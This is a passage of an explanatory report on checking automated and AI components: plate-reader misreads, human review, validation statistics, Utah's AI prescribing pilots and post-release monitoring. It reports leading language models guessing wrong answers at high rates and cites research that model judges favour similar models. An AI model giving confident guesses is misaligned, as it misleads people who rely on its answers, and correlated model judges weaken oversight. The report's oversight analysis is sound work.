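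In autumn 2026, the guessing rate varied widely among leading models. It was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Models that know more don't necessarily guess less. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models for the share of questions it answers correctly.

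Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first answers 59% of the remaining 300 wrongly and declines the rest, which makes 177 wrong answers, or about one in five of all the answers it gives. The second answers only 4% of the remaining 300 wrongly, which makes 12 wrong answers, or about one in sixty. A reviewer who assumes that any answer given is correct will accept far fewer errors from the second model, even though both models answer the same number of questions correctly.

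Rates also change quickly between versions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer who had learned how far to trust one version's confident answers would have had to relearn this for the next. The test measures factual recall, so a component that works from documents the deployer supplies may behave differently.

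### Licence plates in Roseville

Police in Roseville, California, use a license plate reader that is wrong in most of the alerts it raises, but their review process seems to cope with the errors. Cameras from the vendor Flock Safety photograph passing cars, and software reads the plates and compares them with a "hotlist" of wanted vehicles. The Roseville Police Department examined 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles from 2023 and 2024. The software had misread the plate in 1,011 of them (71%) and made a correct match in the other 416.

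According to the department, none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest. It doesn't allow an alert to be the only reason for a stop, and it requires these steps:

| Step | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| A dispatcher compares the photograph with the plate on the hotlist | Misread plate |
| The dispatcher asks the agency that listed the plate whether it is still wanted | Out-of-date list |
| Officers look for the car where the camera last saw it | |
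| An officer checks the physical plate by eye | Misread plate |
| The officer reads the number aloud to the dispatcher | Misread plate |
| The department confirms an active criminal violation before any stop | Out-of-date list |

The department doesn't say how many misreads each step caught. The dispatcher's comparison probably caught most of them, because anyone can tell an 8 from a 9 in a sharp enough photograph. Carscoops reports that confusing those two digits caused repeated alerts about one innocent driver.

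Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* quotes Flock's explanation to Business Insider that Roseville had asked for an unusual installation. According to Flock, the cameras were older models, mounted higher and farther from traffic than it usually recommends, and they faced only the backs of cars to avoid photographing people's faces. This explanation is plausible, but the police department disputed Flock's further claim that the cameras' performance had since improved significantly.

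Flock claims that its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions. A buyer could mistake this for the share of plates read correctly. If each character on a seven-character plate has a 96% chance of being right, independently of the others, the software reads the whole plate correctly about 75% of the time (0.96⁷). The true share would be higher if errors cluster on a few dirty or blurred plates.

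### How very few errors can produce mostly wrong alerts

Techdirt's headline misstates the 71% figure, which is the share of alerts that were misreads. The figure could be that high even if the cameras read almost every passing plate correctly.

Suppose the cameras made 50 million reads over the two years (an invented figure). Then the 1,011 false alerts would be about 2 per 100,000 reads, and the 416 correct ones fewer than 1 per 100,000. The system would have left more than 99.99% of the cars that were not wanted unflagged, but most of its alerts would still have been wrong because so few cars were wanted. Halving the false alerts would only have lowered their share of all alerts from 71% to 55%. For nine alerts in ten to be correct, the system could have raised only about one false alert per million reads.

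Most misreads don't cause an alert, because the cameras trigger one only if the wrong number matches a plate on the hotlist. According to the Institute for Justice, an American legal advocacy group, Flock says its cameras capture 93 of every 100 plates accurately. At that rate, 50 million reads would include 3.5 million misreads, of which only about one in 3,500 would have caused an alert in Roseville. A misread is more likely to match a plate on a longer hotlist, so police who add plates freely should expect more false alerts from the same cameras.

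Checking alerts from license plate cameras doesn't reveal the cars the cameras missed. Techdirt reports at least two cases in which suspects drove through Roseville's network and the cameras didn't get a usable photo of their plates.

### Stops at gunpoint elsewhere

Other police forces have acted on similar errors. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) collected cases from news reports and court records. It analysed 27 cases since 2018, and the accompanying list has grown to 37. In nearly two thirds of the 27, officers pointed guns at innocent people before noticing the mistake. In Toledo, Ohio, in 2024, a camera read a 7 as a 2, and police detained the driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours.

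The Institute, which represents residents suing two cities over their plate readers, has collected cases that show what can happen when nobody compares the plate with the alert in time, but not how common such stops are. Only about a third of the cases began with a machine error. In the rest, people had entered the wrong information, misinterpreted the data or failed to update a list.

In June 2026, police in Minnesota detained a motoring writer who was test-driving a Range Rover, a stop that would have been hard to prevent by looking at the plate. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the writer's explanation. The stolen plates were numbered 34 03 DTM and the writer's were 34 10 DTM, with the middle digits in small type. Police in California had entered the stolen plate as only "34 DTM", and Flock's software also ignored the small digits, so the two matched. An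 officer who compared the photograph with the hotlist would have seen that the large characters matched the entry. To catch the error, the officer would have needed the original theft report, or at least a reason to wonder about the extra digits.

### Correctly read plates on out-of-date lists

Even a plate reader that works perfectly can send police after the wrong person if the list of stolen cars still includes one that its owner has recovered. In 2018, police in Hercules, California, held two brothers at gunpoint because nobody had updated the record of a recovered rental car.

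The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) found this problem on a larger scale in Los Angeles. In August and September 2025, the department's cameras read license plates about 210.6 million times. Officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate matches, but further investigation showed that the cars weren't stolen. Over the same period, alerts led to 337 recoveries of stolen cars and 74 arrests. Officers used high-risk tactics, which typically include drawn guns, in 46 of the 68 stops that ended in an arrest.

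These outcomes come from Axon cameras inside police cars, not from Flock's cameras on poles. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that police pulled over 161 innocent people, but the audit doesn't give the number of stops that resulted from the 161 alerts. The department replied that such errors generally happen because another police force or the owner is slow to clear a plate from a list. Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight* reports that the department then let its agreement with Flock expire, which Flock called a pause.

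An officer can't catch this kind of error by comparing the photograph with the list, because the two agree. The officer has to ask the agency that listed the car, and even that may fail if the agency relies on the same record it forgot to update. Automatic expiry also helps. Plates that Los Angeles officers add by hand expire after three days, and Roseville's after 30, but entries in the state's database stay until somebody removes them.

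### What effective review needs

To catch errors, reviewers most need evidence that the component did not supply. Roseville's officers can look at the physical plate. A doctor can have the patient, an earlier scan or a blood test, but the radiologists in the mammography experiment had only the image the "AI" had supposedly read, and reading it was the hard part of the job. Accepting a suggestion becomes more tempting as checking it gets closer to redoing the whole task.

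Ratings from other models may help reviewers catch errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were deliberately wrong. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both additions together, so the benefit may not come from the traffic light. Models that share training data may also make the same mistakes.

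Reviewers also need the authority to reject an output, and it matters what happens if they do nothing. In Roseville, nothing happens until several people have confirmed the alert, so an officer who doubts it can simply not confirm it. A nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert, by contrast, has to take responsibility for the patient if the alert was right. None of the experiments here tested the effect of authority, but reviewers who need a manager's permission to disagree probably do so less often than those who don't.

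Reviewers need time mostly to collect outside evidence. A license plate alert in a Los Angeles patrol car doesn't immediately show officers why the plate is on the list. They have to look up the reason on the car's computer, possibly while following the vehicle, and department policy requires only that they try to verify the alert before a stop.

A deployer can use a record of rejections to check whether its review works. Roseville knows that 71% of its alerts were misreads because staff later classified them. Los Angeles can't produce a comparable figure because Axon's software records "no action taken" when an officer chooses nothing, so a rejected alert looks the same as one that nobody had time for. Of the 5,911 different plates that set off alerts, 4,575 were recorded that way. Rite Aid had a similar gap because of its missing records.

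A record of what reviewers rejected doesn't include the errors they accepted. A deployer can estimate how many they accepted by occasionally inserting cases with known wrong outputs, as the trials did, as long as someone removes those cases before they affect a real patient or driver. If reviewers accept 6 of 20 planted errors, they are probably accepting a substantial share of the real ones.

### The cost in labour

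Roseville's process is manageable because the city gets about two of these alerts a day. If each alert took ten minutes (an invented figure), staff would have spent 238 hours on them over the two years, mostly on misreads. That is about 34 minutes for every correct alert.

Police in Oakland, California, get more camera alerts than their staff can handle. Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts* reports that the city's Flock cameras produced more than 1.09 million hotlist alerts in 2025. Spending even one minute on each would take about 50 hours of work every day. The police left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off because they didn't have the resources to respond.

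Switching alerts off is a visible decision, but staff who face too many false alarms may instead stop paying attention to them, which people in hospitals call alert fatigue. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common reason people disregard automation that could help them. Reviewers can therefore learn to ignore a component that often makes errors, just as they can come to trust one too much when its errors are rare.

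A deployer can estimate the daily workload before installing the component by multiplying the expected number of flags per day by the minutes a proper check takes. If its staff can't check that many flags, the deployer can raise the threshold, shorten the list or limit the component to cases where a flag matters most, but it will then miss more true cases.

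## How to verify a component independently

Deployers can find many of a component's errors before their staff have to catch them one at a time. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work, and each can expose problems that the earlier ones can't.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement of use | A product that doesn't fit the job | How well the product performs |
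| Retrospective test on local cases | Sensitivity, PPV and a suitable threshold for the site | Faults in the live connection |
| End-to-end test | Wrong units, dropped settings, lost outputs | How often the component is wrong |
| Silent trial | Late or missing live data, the number of flags per day | How staff respond to the flags |
| Staged release | Staff behaviour, and errors that appear only in use | Very rare errors |
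| Monitoring | Changes after release | Errors that nobody ever labels |

### Deciding what would count as failure

The statement of use should specify which cases the component will receive, what counts as a true case, what staff will do with each output, and which errors the deployer won't accept. Utah's two pilots of AI prescribing show how narrow such a statement can be. In one, the AI handles mild to moderate acne, and cases that need more than a cream or gel go to a clinician. In the other, the AI may renew existing prescriptions but may not start new ones, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

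Some errors matter much more than others. A clinic might tolerate an acne program that picks the second-best cream for one patient in twenty, but not one that prescribes something the patient is allergic to. No finite test can prove that an error never happens, so the deployer should set a numerical limit, such as fewer than one allergic patient in 1,000. It should also set its pass marks before seeing any results, because almost any result can look acceptable to people who have spent months on a purchase.

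### How many local cases a test needs

In a retrospective test, the deployer runs the component on past cases whose outcomes it knows. The 95% margin of error for a measured sensitivity s is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √[s(1 − s) / n]

where n is the number of true cases. With 100 true cases and a measured sensitivity of 80%, the margin is about 8 points, so the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. If the deployer's pass mark was 75%, this test hasn't shown that the component meets it.

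Only patients who have the condition count towards the sample size for sensitivity. At a prevalence of 4%, a hospital needs about 2,500 patients to get 100 with the condition, and halving the margin of error would take 10,000. Specificity can be estimated much more precisely, since the same 2,500 patients include 2,400 without the condition. Estimates for smaller groups are much less precise. If 20 of the 100 patients with the condition are over 80, the margin of error for sensitivity in that group is about 17 percentage points.

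Rare errors need a different calculation, because a test may not find any. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent cases contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Three hundred test cases without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 such cases. For n cases, a single failure raises the upper bound on the rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n. The cases must also be independent, so 300 scans of 30 patients are weaker evidence than 300 scans of different people.

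The same rule shows why counting missed cases takes a lot of work. Suppose a component flags 400 of 2,500 past cases, and specialists confirm that 80 of those are true. To save time, they read only 300 of the 2,100 unflagged cases and find no misses. Up to 1% of the unflagged cases, or 21, could still be true ones. Sensitivity could therefore be as low as 80 out of 101, or 79%.

Testing on stored records can also make a component look more accurate than it is. A laboratory result that reached the file at noon may be stamped 8 a.m., when the blood was drawn, so the test may give the component a result that it would not have had that morning.

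### Explaining a gap between the vendor's result and a local one

Suppose a vendor measured 90% sensitivity in 400 true cases and a deployer measures 80% in 100. The margins of error are 2.9 and 7.8 points, so the margin for the difference is √(2.9² + 7.8²) = 8.4 points, and the 10-point gap is probably real. With only 50 local true cases, the margin for the difference would be 11.5 points, and chance alone could explain the gap.

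If chance doesn't explain the gap between local and vendor-reported performance, the deployer can run the vendor's cases through the local installation to look for a connection fault, and relabel its own cases with the vendor's outcome definition. Any remaining gap comes from differences in the patients or from the component itself. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose separating these two causes by measuring how similar each local patient is to the patients in the development data.

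They measure similarity with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. They train it only on the development data, so it reconstructs unfamiliar kinds of patient worse than familiar ones. They use the size of the reconstruction error to measure how unusual a patient is. A vendor could give hospitals the trained autoencoder without sharing any patient records.

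Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried their approach on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals, using a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure. They built the model on data from four hospitals, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each hospital had been the test site once. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower scores are better.

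At four of the five hospitals, the model did worse than it had on held-out patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data. The researchers then reweighted each outside hospital's patients to match the patient mix in the development data. The gap shrank or disappeared at three of the four, which suggests that the model was sound but the patients were different. At the fourth, much of the gap remained, and a difference in patient mix can't explain that part. The model may have overfitted its training data, or the same patient characteristics may carry a different risk there (concept shift). Chance may also have contributed, because that hospital recorded only about 45 deaths.

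A hospital also needs to know how the component performs on patients who differ from those in the vendor's development data. Azizmalayeri and colleagues split each outside hospital's patients into those similar to the development data and those dissimilar to it. Predictions were markedly worse for the dissimilar patients at all five hospitals. At two hospitals this group was small, so the researchers suggest using the model unchanged but withholding its predictions for dissimilar patients. At the other three the group was large enough that they recommend adapting the model.

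| Result on similar cases | Result on dissimilar cases | Likely explanation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The component carries over | Go on to the next check |
| Good | Poor | Unfamiliar cases | Withhold outputs on those cases, or retrain |
| Poor | Good or poor | Concept shift, a connection fault or a weak component | Stop and investigate |

The Dutch results are harder to interpret because Brier scores also get worse where deaths are more common. Predicting the average risk for every patient gives a Brier score of 0.032 in a group where 3.3% die and 0.074 in a group where 8% die. If the unusual patients were also sicker, part of their worse score comes from their higher death rate rather than from worse predictions. The cut-off between "similar" and "dissimilar" patients is also arbitrary, so a deployer should check whether its conclusion holds with a different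 one.

### From stored records to live data

For an end-to-end test, the deployer sends cases with known answers through the whole system and checks what reaches the person or program at the other end. A few dozen cases can be enough, because a wrong unit or a dropped setting usually affects every case of a given type. The cases should include awkward ones, such as a late blood result, a blank field, two patients with the same name, and a weight in pounds. Passing is weak evidence of accuracy, because by the 3/n rule, 30 perfect results are compatible with a failure rate of 10%.

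The next check is a silent trial, in which the model runs on live data but staff don't see its outputs. Mass General Brigham ran one with Epic's sepsis model. The trial shows how many flags staff would get per shift and whether the data arrive in time, and it lets the deployer set a threshold using the scores the model gives its own patients. It is also the last chance to measure accuracy before staff responses affect the results. Once the model is in use, a nurse may respond to a correct sepsis warning so early that the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, and the warning will be counted as a false alarm.

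A silent trial has to run long enough to collect the number of cases calculated earlier. A hospital with 30 relevant cases a day needs about 12 weeks to collect 2,500. Staff who decide which cases were real shouldn't see the component's scores until they have finished.

### Utah's staged releases

In a staged release, staff act on the outputs under supervision that the deployer relaxes as results come in. Utah is now trying this with an AI that writes new prescriptions for acne, in a one-year pilot that the company Nolla Health began in October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

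If the physicians never find an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to 600 and the bound to 0.5%.) A bound this size may be good enough for acne creams, where most mistakes do little harm and patients check in every week, but it would be far too high for a drug that could kill someone if the AI chose wrongly.

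These bounds also assume that the physicians notice every error, but automation bias could well cause them to miss some. If they catch only half, finding no errors in 100 patients is compatible with a true error rate of about 6%, and finding none in 500 patients with about 1.2%. Nolla could ask a physician to make the decision for a random share of patients before seeing the AI's choice, and count how often the physician and the AI disagree.

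Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases. If all of those results were correct and the cases were typical of live patients, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.03%, much lower than the pilot's first 500 patients could establish. Before relying on these tests, Utah would need to know how many errors there were, who decided what counted as an error, and whether the photographs resembled those patients take at home.

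In an earlier pilot, which Utah announced in January 2026, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If they find no errors in a class, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 1.2%. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that they then check a random sample of about 10%. A sample that size is likely to catch common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If the AI makes ten faulty renewals, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the sample includes none of them.

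Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that Doctronic told Utah's regulators its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases. Four mismatches in 500 give an upper bound of about 1.8% on the mismatch rate. But the company reviewed the cases itself, and they came from urgent care, where treatment decisions differ from deciding whether someone should stay on the same blood-pressure tablets.

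In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was still approving every prescription renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that the AI would have to show consistent safety before that changed. In the next phase, a physician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In the third phase, physicians review only random samples.

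The state's answer is reasonable for the first phase, when a physician can stop a bad renewal, but it doesn't specify how much evidence will justify the later phases. "Consistent safety" is a better condition than a fixed number of patients, because a series of errors can delay the component's move to the next phase, but it still needs a numerical threshold. To show fewer than one serious error per 1,000 renewals, Doctronic would need about 3,000 consecutive renewals without a serious error.

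### When two checkers miss the same errors

Deployers often add a second check, such as another AI model, and assume that it will catch most of what the first one misses. If two checkers each miss a share p of errors, the share that both miss is

joint misses = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. It is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they always miss the same errors. Suppose each misses 10% of errors.

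| Correlation ρ | Errors that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

If the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second catches less than half of the errors the first one misses. A weaker checker would do better if its misses were independent of the first's. For example, if the first checker missed 10% of errors and the weaker one missed 30%, only 3% would get past both.

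Errors can be correlated even when the people who made the checkers never spoke to each other. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, each working alone, wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran all of them on a million test inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. Some inputs were harder than others, and different students made mistakes on the same ones.

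Language models have the same problem, and they share much of their training data. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

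The 60% isn't a value of ρ, because it is based only on questions that both models got wrong. A deployer can estimate ρ for its own task by giving both checkers a set of outputs with known errors and counting the errors that both miss. A second language model will probably help less than its marketing suggests. A blood test, a phone call to the agency that listed a stolen car or a rule that rejects impossible doses may be cruder, but its errors are more likely to differ from the first checker's.

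### Monitoring after release

The easiest monitoring method is to count things the system already records, such as flags per week, blank inputs and outputs that staff reject. If a component normally raises 100 flags a week, chance will usually keep the count between about 80 and 120, so a week with 50 deserves an investigation but one with 92 doesn't. The count can also stay the same while the component gets worse, for example if it loses 20 correct flags and gains 20 false ones.

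To measure a component's accuracy, someone has to determine the correct answer for a sample of cases, including ones the component didn't flag. The deployer can spread this checking over time, and should do more of it after an update. It can also learn from other sites' mistakes. According to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026), health care providers can now report AI-related risks to a shared network. A hospital can learn from such reports which failures to look for, but not how common they are, since nobody reports the cases that went well.

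### Monitoring without correct answers

Several methods try to detect a fall in accuracy from the inputs alone. One of the most developed is D3M, which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues tested on images and hospital records in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (2025). D3M trains many slightly different versions of a model's last layer, all of which fit the training data well. The versions therefore mostly agree on familiar cases, but they can disagree on unfamiliar ones, so more disagreement suggests that the model's predictions may be unreliable.

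For a batch of m cases, D3M calculates how often each version k disagrees with the main model, and keeps the highest rate:

φ = maxₖ (number of cases where version k and the main model disagree) / m

Before release, the developer calculates φ for many batches of familiar data to learn its normal range. After release, D3M raises an alarm if φ for a new batch is higher than 90% of those values. The developer can choose a stricter limit. With this one, a hospital that checked once a month would have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing had changed.

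Nguyen and colleagues tried D3M on three public datasets where the model was known to do worse on the new data. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm.

| New data | Batches of 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A newly collected set of everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

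Detecting a problem from 50 unlabelled slides is impressive. The results on heart-disease records are much less reliable, with a standard deviation of 33 points across repeated runs with 50 cases. In a separate test on hospital admissions, D3M raised few false alarms over several years in which the patients changed but the model's accuracy hardly did. This is useful because many simpler methods react to any change in the inputs, even a harmless one.

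D3M's guarantees assume that the right answer for a given input hasn't changed. D3M therefore can't detect pure concept shift, as in the example of the pharmacist's email. The inputs look the same as before, so the versions agree as much as before and D3M raises no alarm. The same would happen if a hospital changed its definition of pneumonia.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a second failure, which occurs when the versions already disagree a lot on familiar data. Disagreement on new data may then not stand out, and D3M detects a real decline about as rarely as it raises a false alarm. This is more likely if the model was poor to begin with. D3M also requires access to the model's internals, so usually only the vendor can install it. A deployer that reaches a language model through an API can ask whether the vendor runs something similar, but will still need to label some cases itself.

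### How often hospitals check

More hospitals are testing their models, but many still don't do it consistently. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used a national survey with 4,055 yearly responses from 2,562 hospitals. Among hospitals that used machine learning or other predictive models, the share that evaluated all or most of them for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. The share that did so for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% evaluated and monitored models after installing them.

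Hospitals often do all of these checks or none. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the 2024 survey to examine whether hospitals did three things for most of their predictive models: check accuracy, check for bias and monitor the models after release. Of the hospitals that used such models, 46.7% did all three and 32.6% did none. (In their sample, 65.6% checked accuracy, a little below the other study's figure.) Of the hospitals that did none, 28.2% were already using generative AI inside their record systems.

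A hospital that answers "yes" may have tested a model on 20 cases or on 20,000, so these figures probably overstate how many hospitals have useful evidence. Huang and colleagues also found a slightly alarming rise in the share of hospitals that weren't sure who had developed their models, from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A hospital that doesn't know who built a model will find it hard to ask what data the model learned from.

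### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act puts most of the testing on the vendor. For high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, the vendor must supply instructions giving the system's purpose, its measured accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. The deployer must follow those instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The deployer must also make sure that any input data it controls suit the system's purpose. The Act doesn't expressly require deployers to measure accuracy on their own cases. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these.

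SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk from American bank supervisors, called on banks to validate their own use of vendors' models, obtain the vendors' test results, and compare a model's outputs with what happened. People who had neither built the model nor depended on it were to do much of this work. If a vendor kept the model's workings secret, the bank was to rely more on tests of the model's behaviour. A hospital would need to do much the same with a sepsis model.

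US health rules have focused on disclosure. A 2024 federal rule required developers of certified health record software, from January 2025, to give hospitals specified information about the predictive tools they supply, including how the developer had tested them. In December 2025 the government proposed to drop that requirement. A separate anti-discrimination rule required hospitals, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. Neither rule required hospitals to measure a tool's sensitivity or PPV on their own patients.

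A deployer can therefore comply with most of these rules and still not know how well its component works.

### Sites with few cases and few staff

A small hospital may reasonably object that it can't do all this. If it had 1,000 relevant cases a year and a prevalence of 4%, it would see only 40 true cases, so its margin of error for a sensitivity of 80% would be about 12 percentage points. It may also have nobody who can run the analysis. Requiring a full local validation could deprive its patients of a good component, or lead the hospital to report a test it didn't really do.

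But a small test can expose a very bad component. Suppose a vendor promises 80% sensitivity, and the hospital worries that the real figure is 33%, as it was for Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan. The hospital tests the component on 20 true cases and accepts it if it catches at least 12. This test would reject a component with 80% sensitivity about 1% of the time and accept one with 33% sensitivity about as often. This hospital would need about six months to collect 20 true cases, but it could run the test immediately if it has old records. The test couldn't reliably distinguish 80% from 70%, but that difference is less urgent.

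Small hospitals can save effort by choosing components whose mistakes are easy to see and fix, and by starting with an end-to-end test, which takes a few dozen cases. If a component could do serious harm and a hospital can't test it even roughly, the hospital has a good reason to wait until similar hospitals have published their results.

### Who tests, who pays and who sees the results

Sharing the work is the most obvious way to help small sites. Twenty hospitals with 40 true cases a year each would have 800 between them, enough for a margin of error of about 3 points. But the pooled figure would be an average, which can hide differences between sites. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, performed very differently at different hospitals in one network. The group should also publish each hospital's result and margin of error, so that new members can check the results from hospitals most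 like their own. Members would normally share the cost, which gives them a reason to share bad results too.

Outside assessors are another option. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure in which an assessor interviews everyone from managers to the people the system affects, compares the project with a list of good practices, and writes a report with recommendations. They tried it on two tools, one that labels business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the procedure. The early results were encouraging, but most of the evidence comes from the people who designed the procedure.

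Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off between internal assessors, who may have a conflict of interest, and outside assessors, who may not get the data they need. An outside assessor is also less independent if the vendor chooses them, pays the fee and decides whether to publish. The assessor then has a reason to be lenient, and buyers may see only the favourable reports. A good report on how an organisation built its product also can't replace a local measurement. Kim and colleagues say they haven't tried to show that better processes lead to better outcomes.

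Utah's pilots offer some useful contract terms. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla responsible for monitoring its own AI, but lets the state and state-vetted auditors receive de-identified patient data for statistical validation. It also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability in its terms of service for physical harm from the AI's outputs, the opposite of what Rite Aid accepted from its first facial recognition vendor. The state doesn't endorse the product. It has offered to review the Doctronic pilot's data with the medical board, including how often the AI and physicians agree.

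For many small deployers, the most practical option is for the vendor to run a test on the deployer's own cases. The vendor has the staff, knows the software, and can include the cost in the price. But it might choose the cases, outcome definition or threshold that gives the best result. The deployer can prevent most of this by fixing all three in advance and keeping the outcomes to itself. At a hospital, for example, the vendor returns a score for every case, and a staff member compares the scores with what happened to the patients, which takes a spreadsheet and perhaps an afternoon. The contract should let the hospital keep the results and show them to other hospitals.
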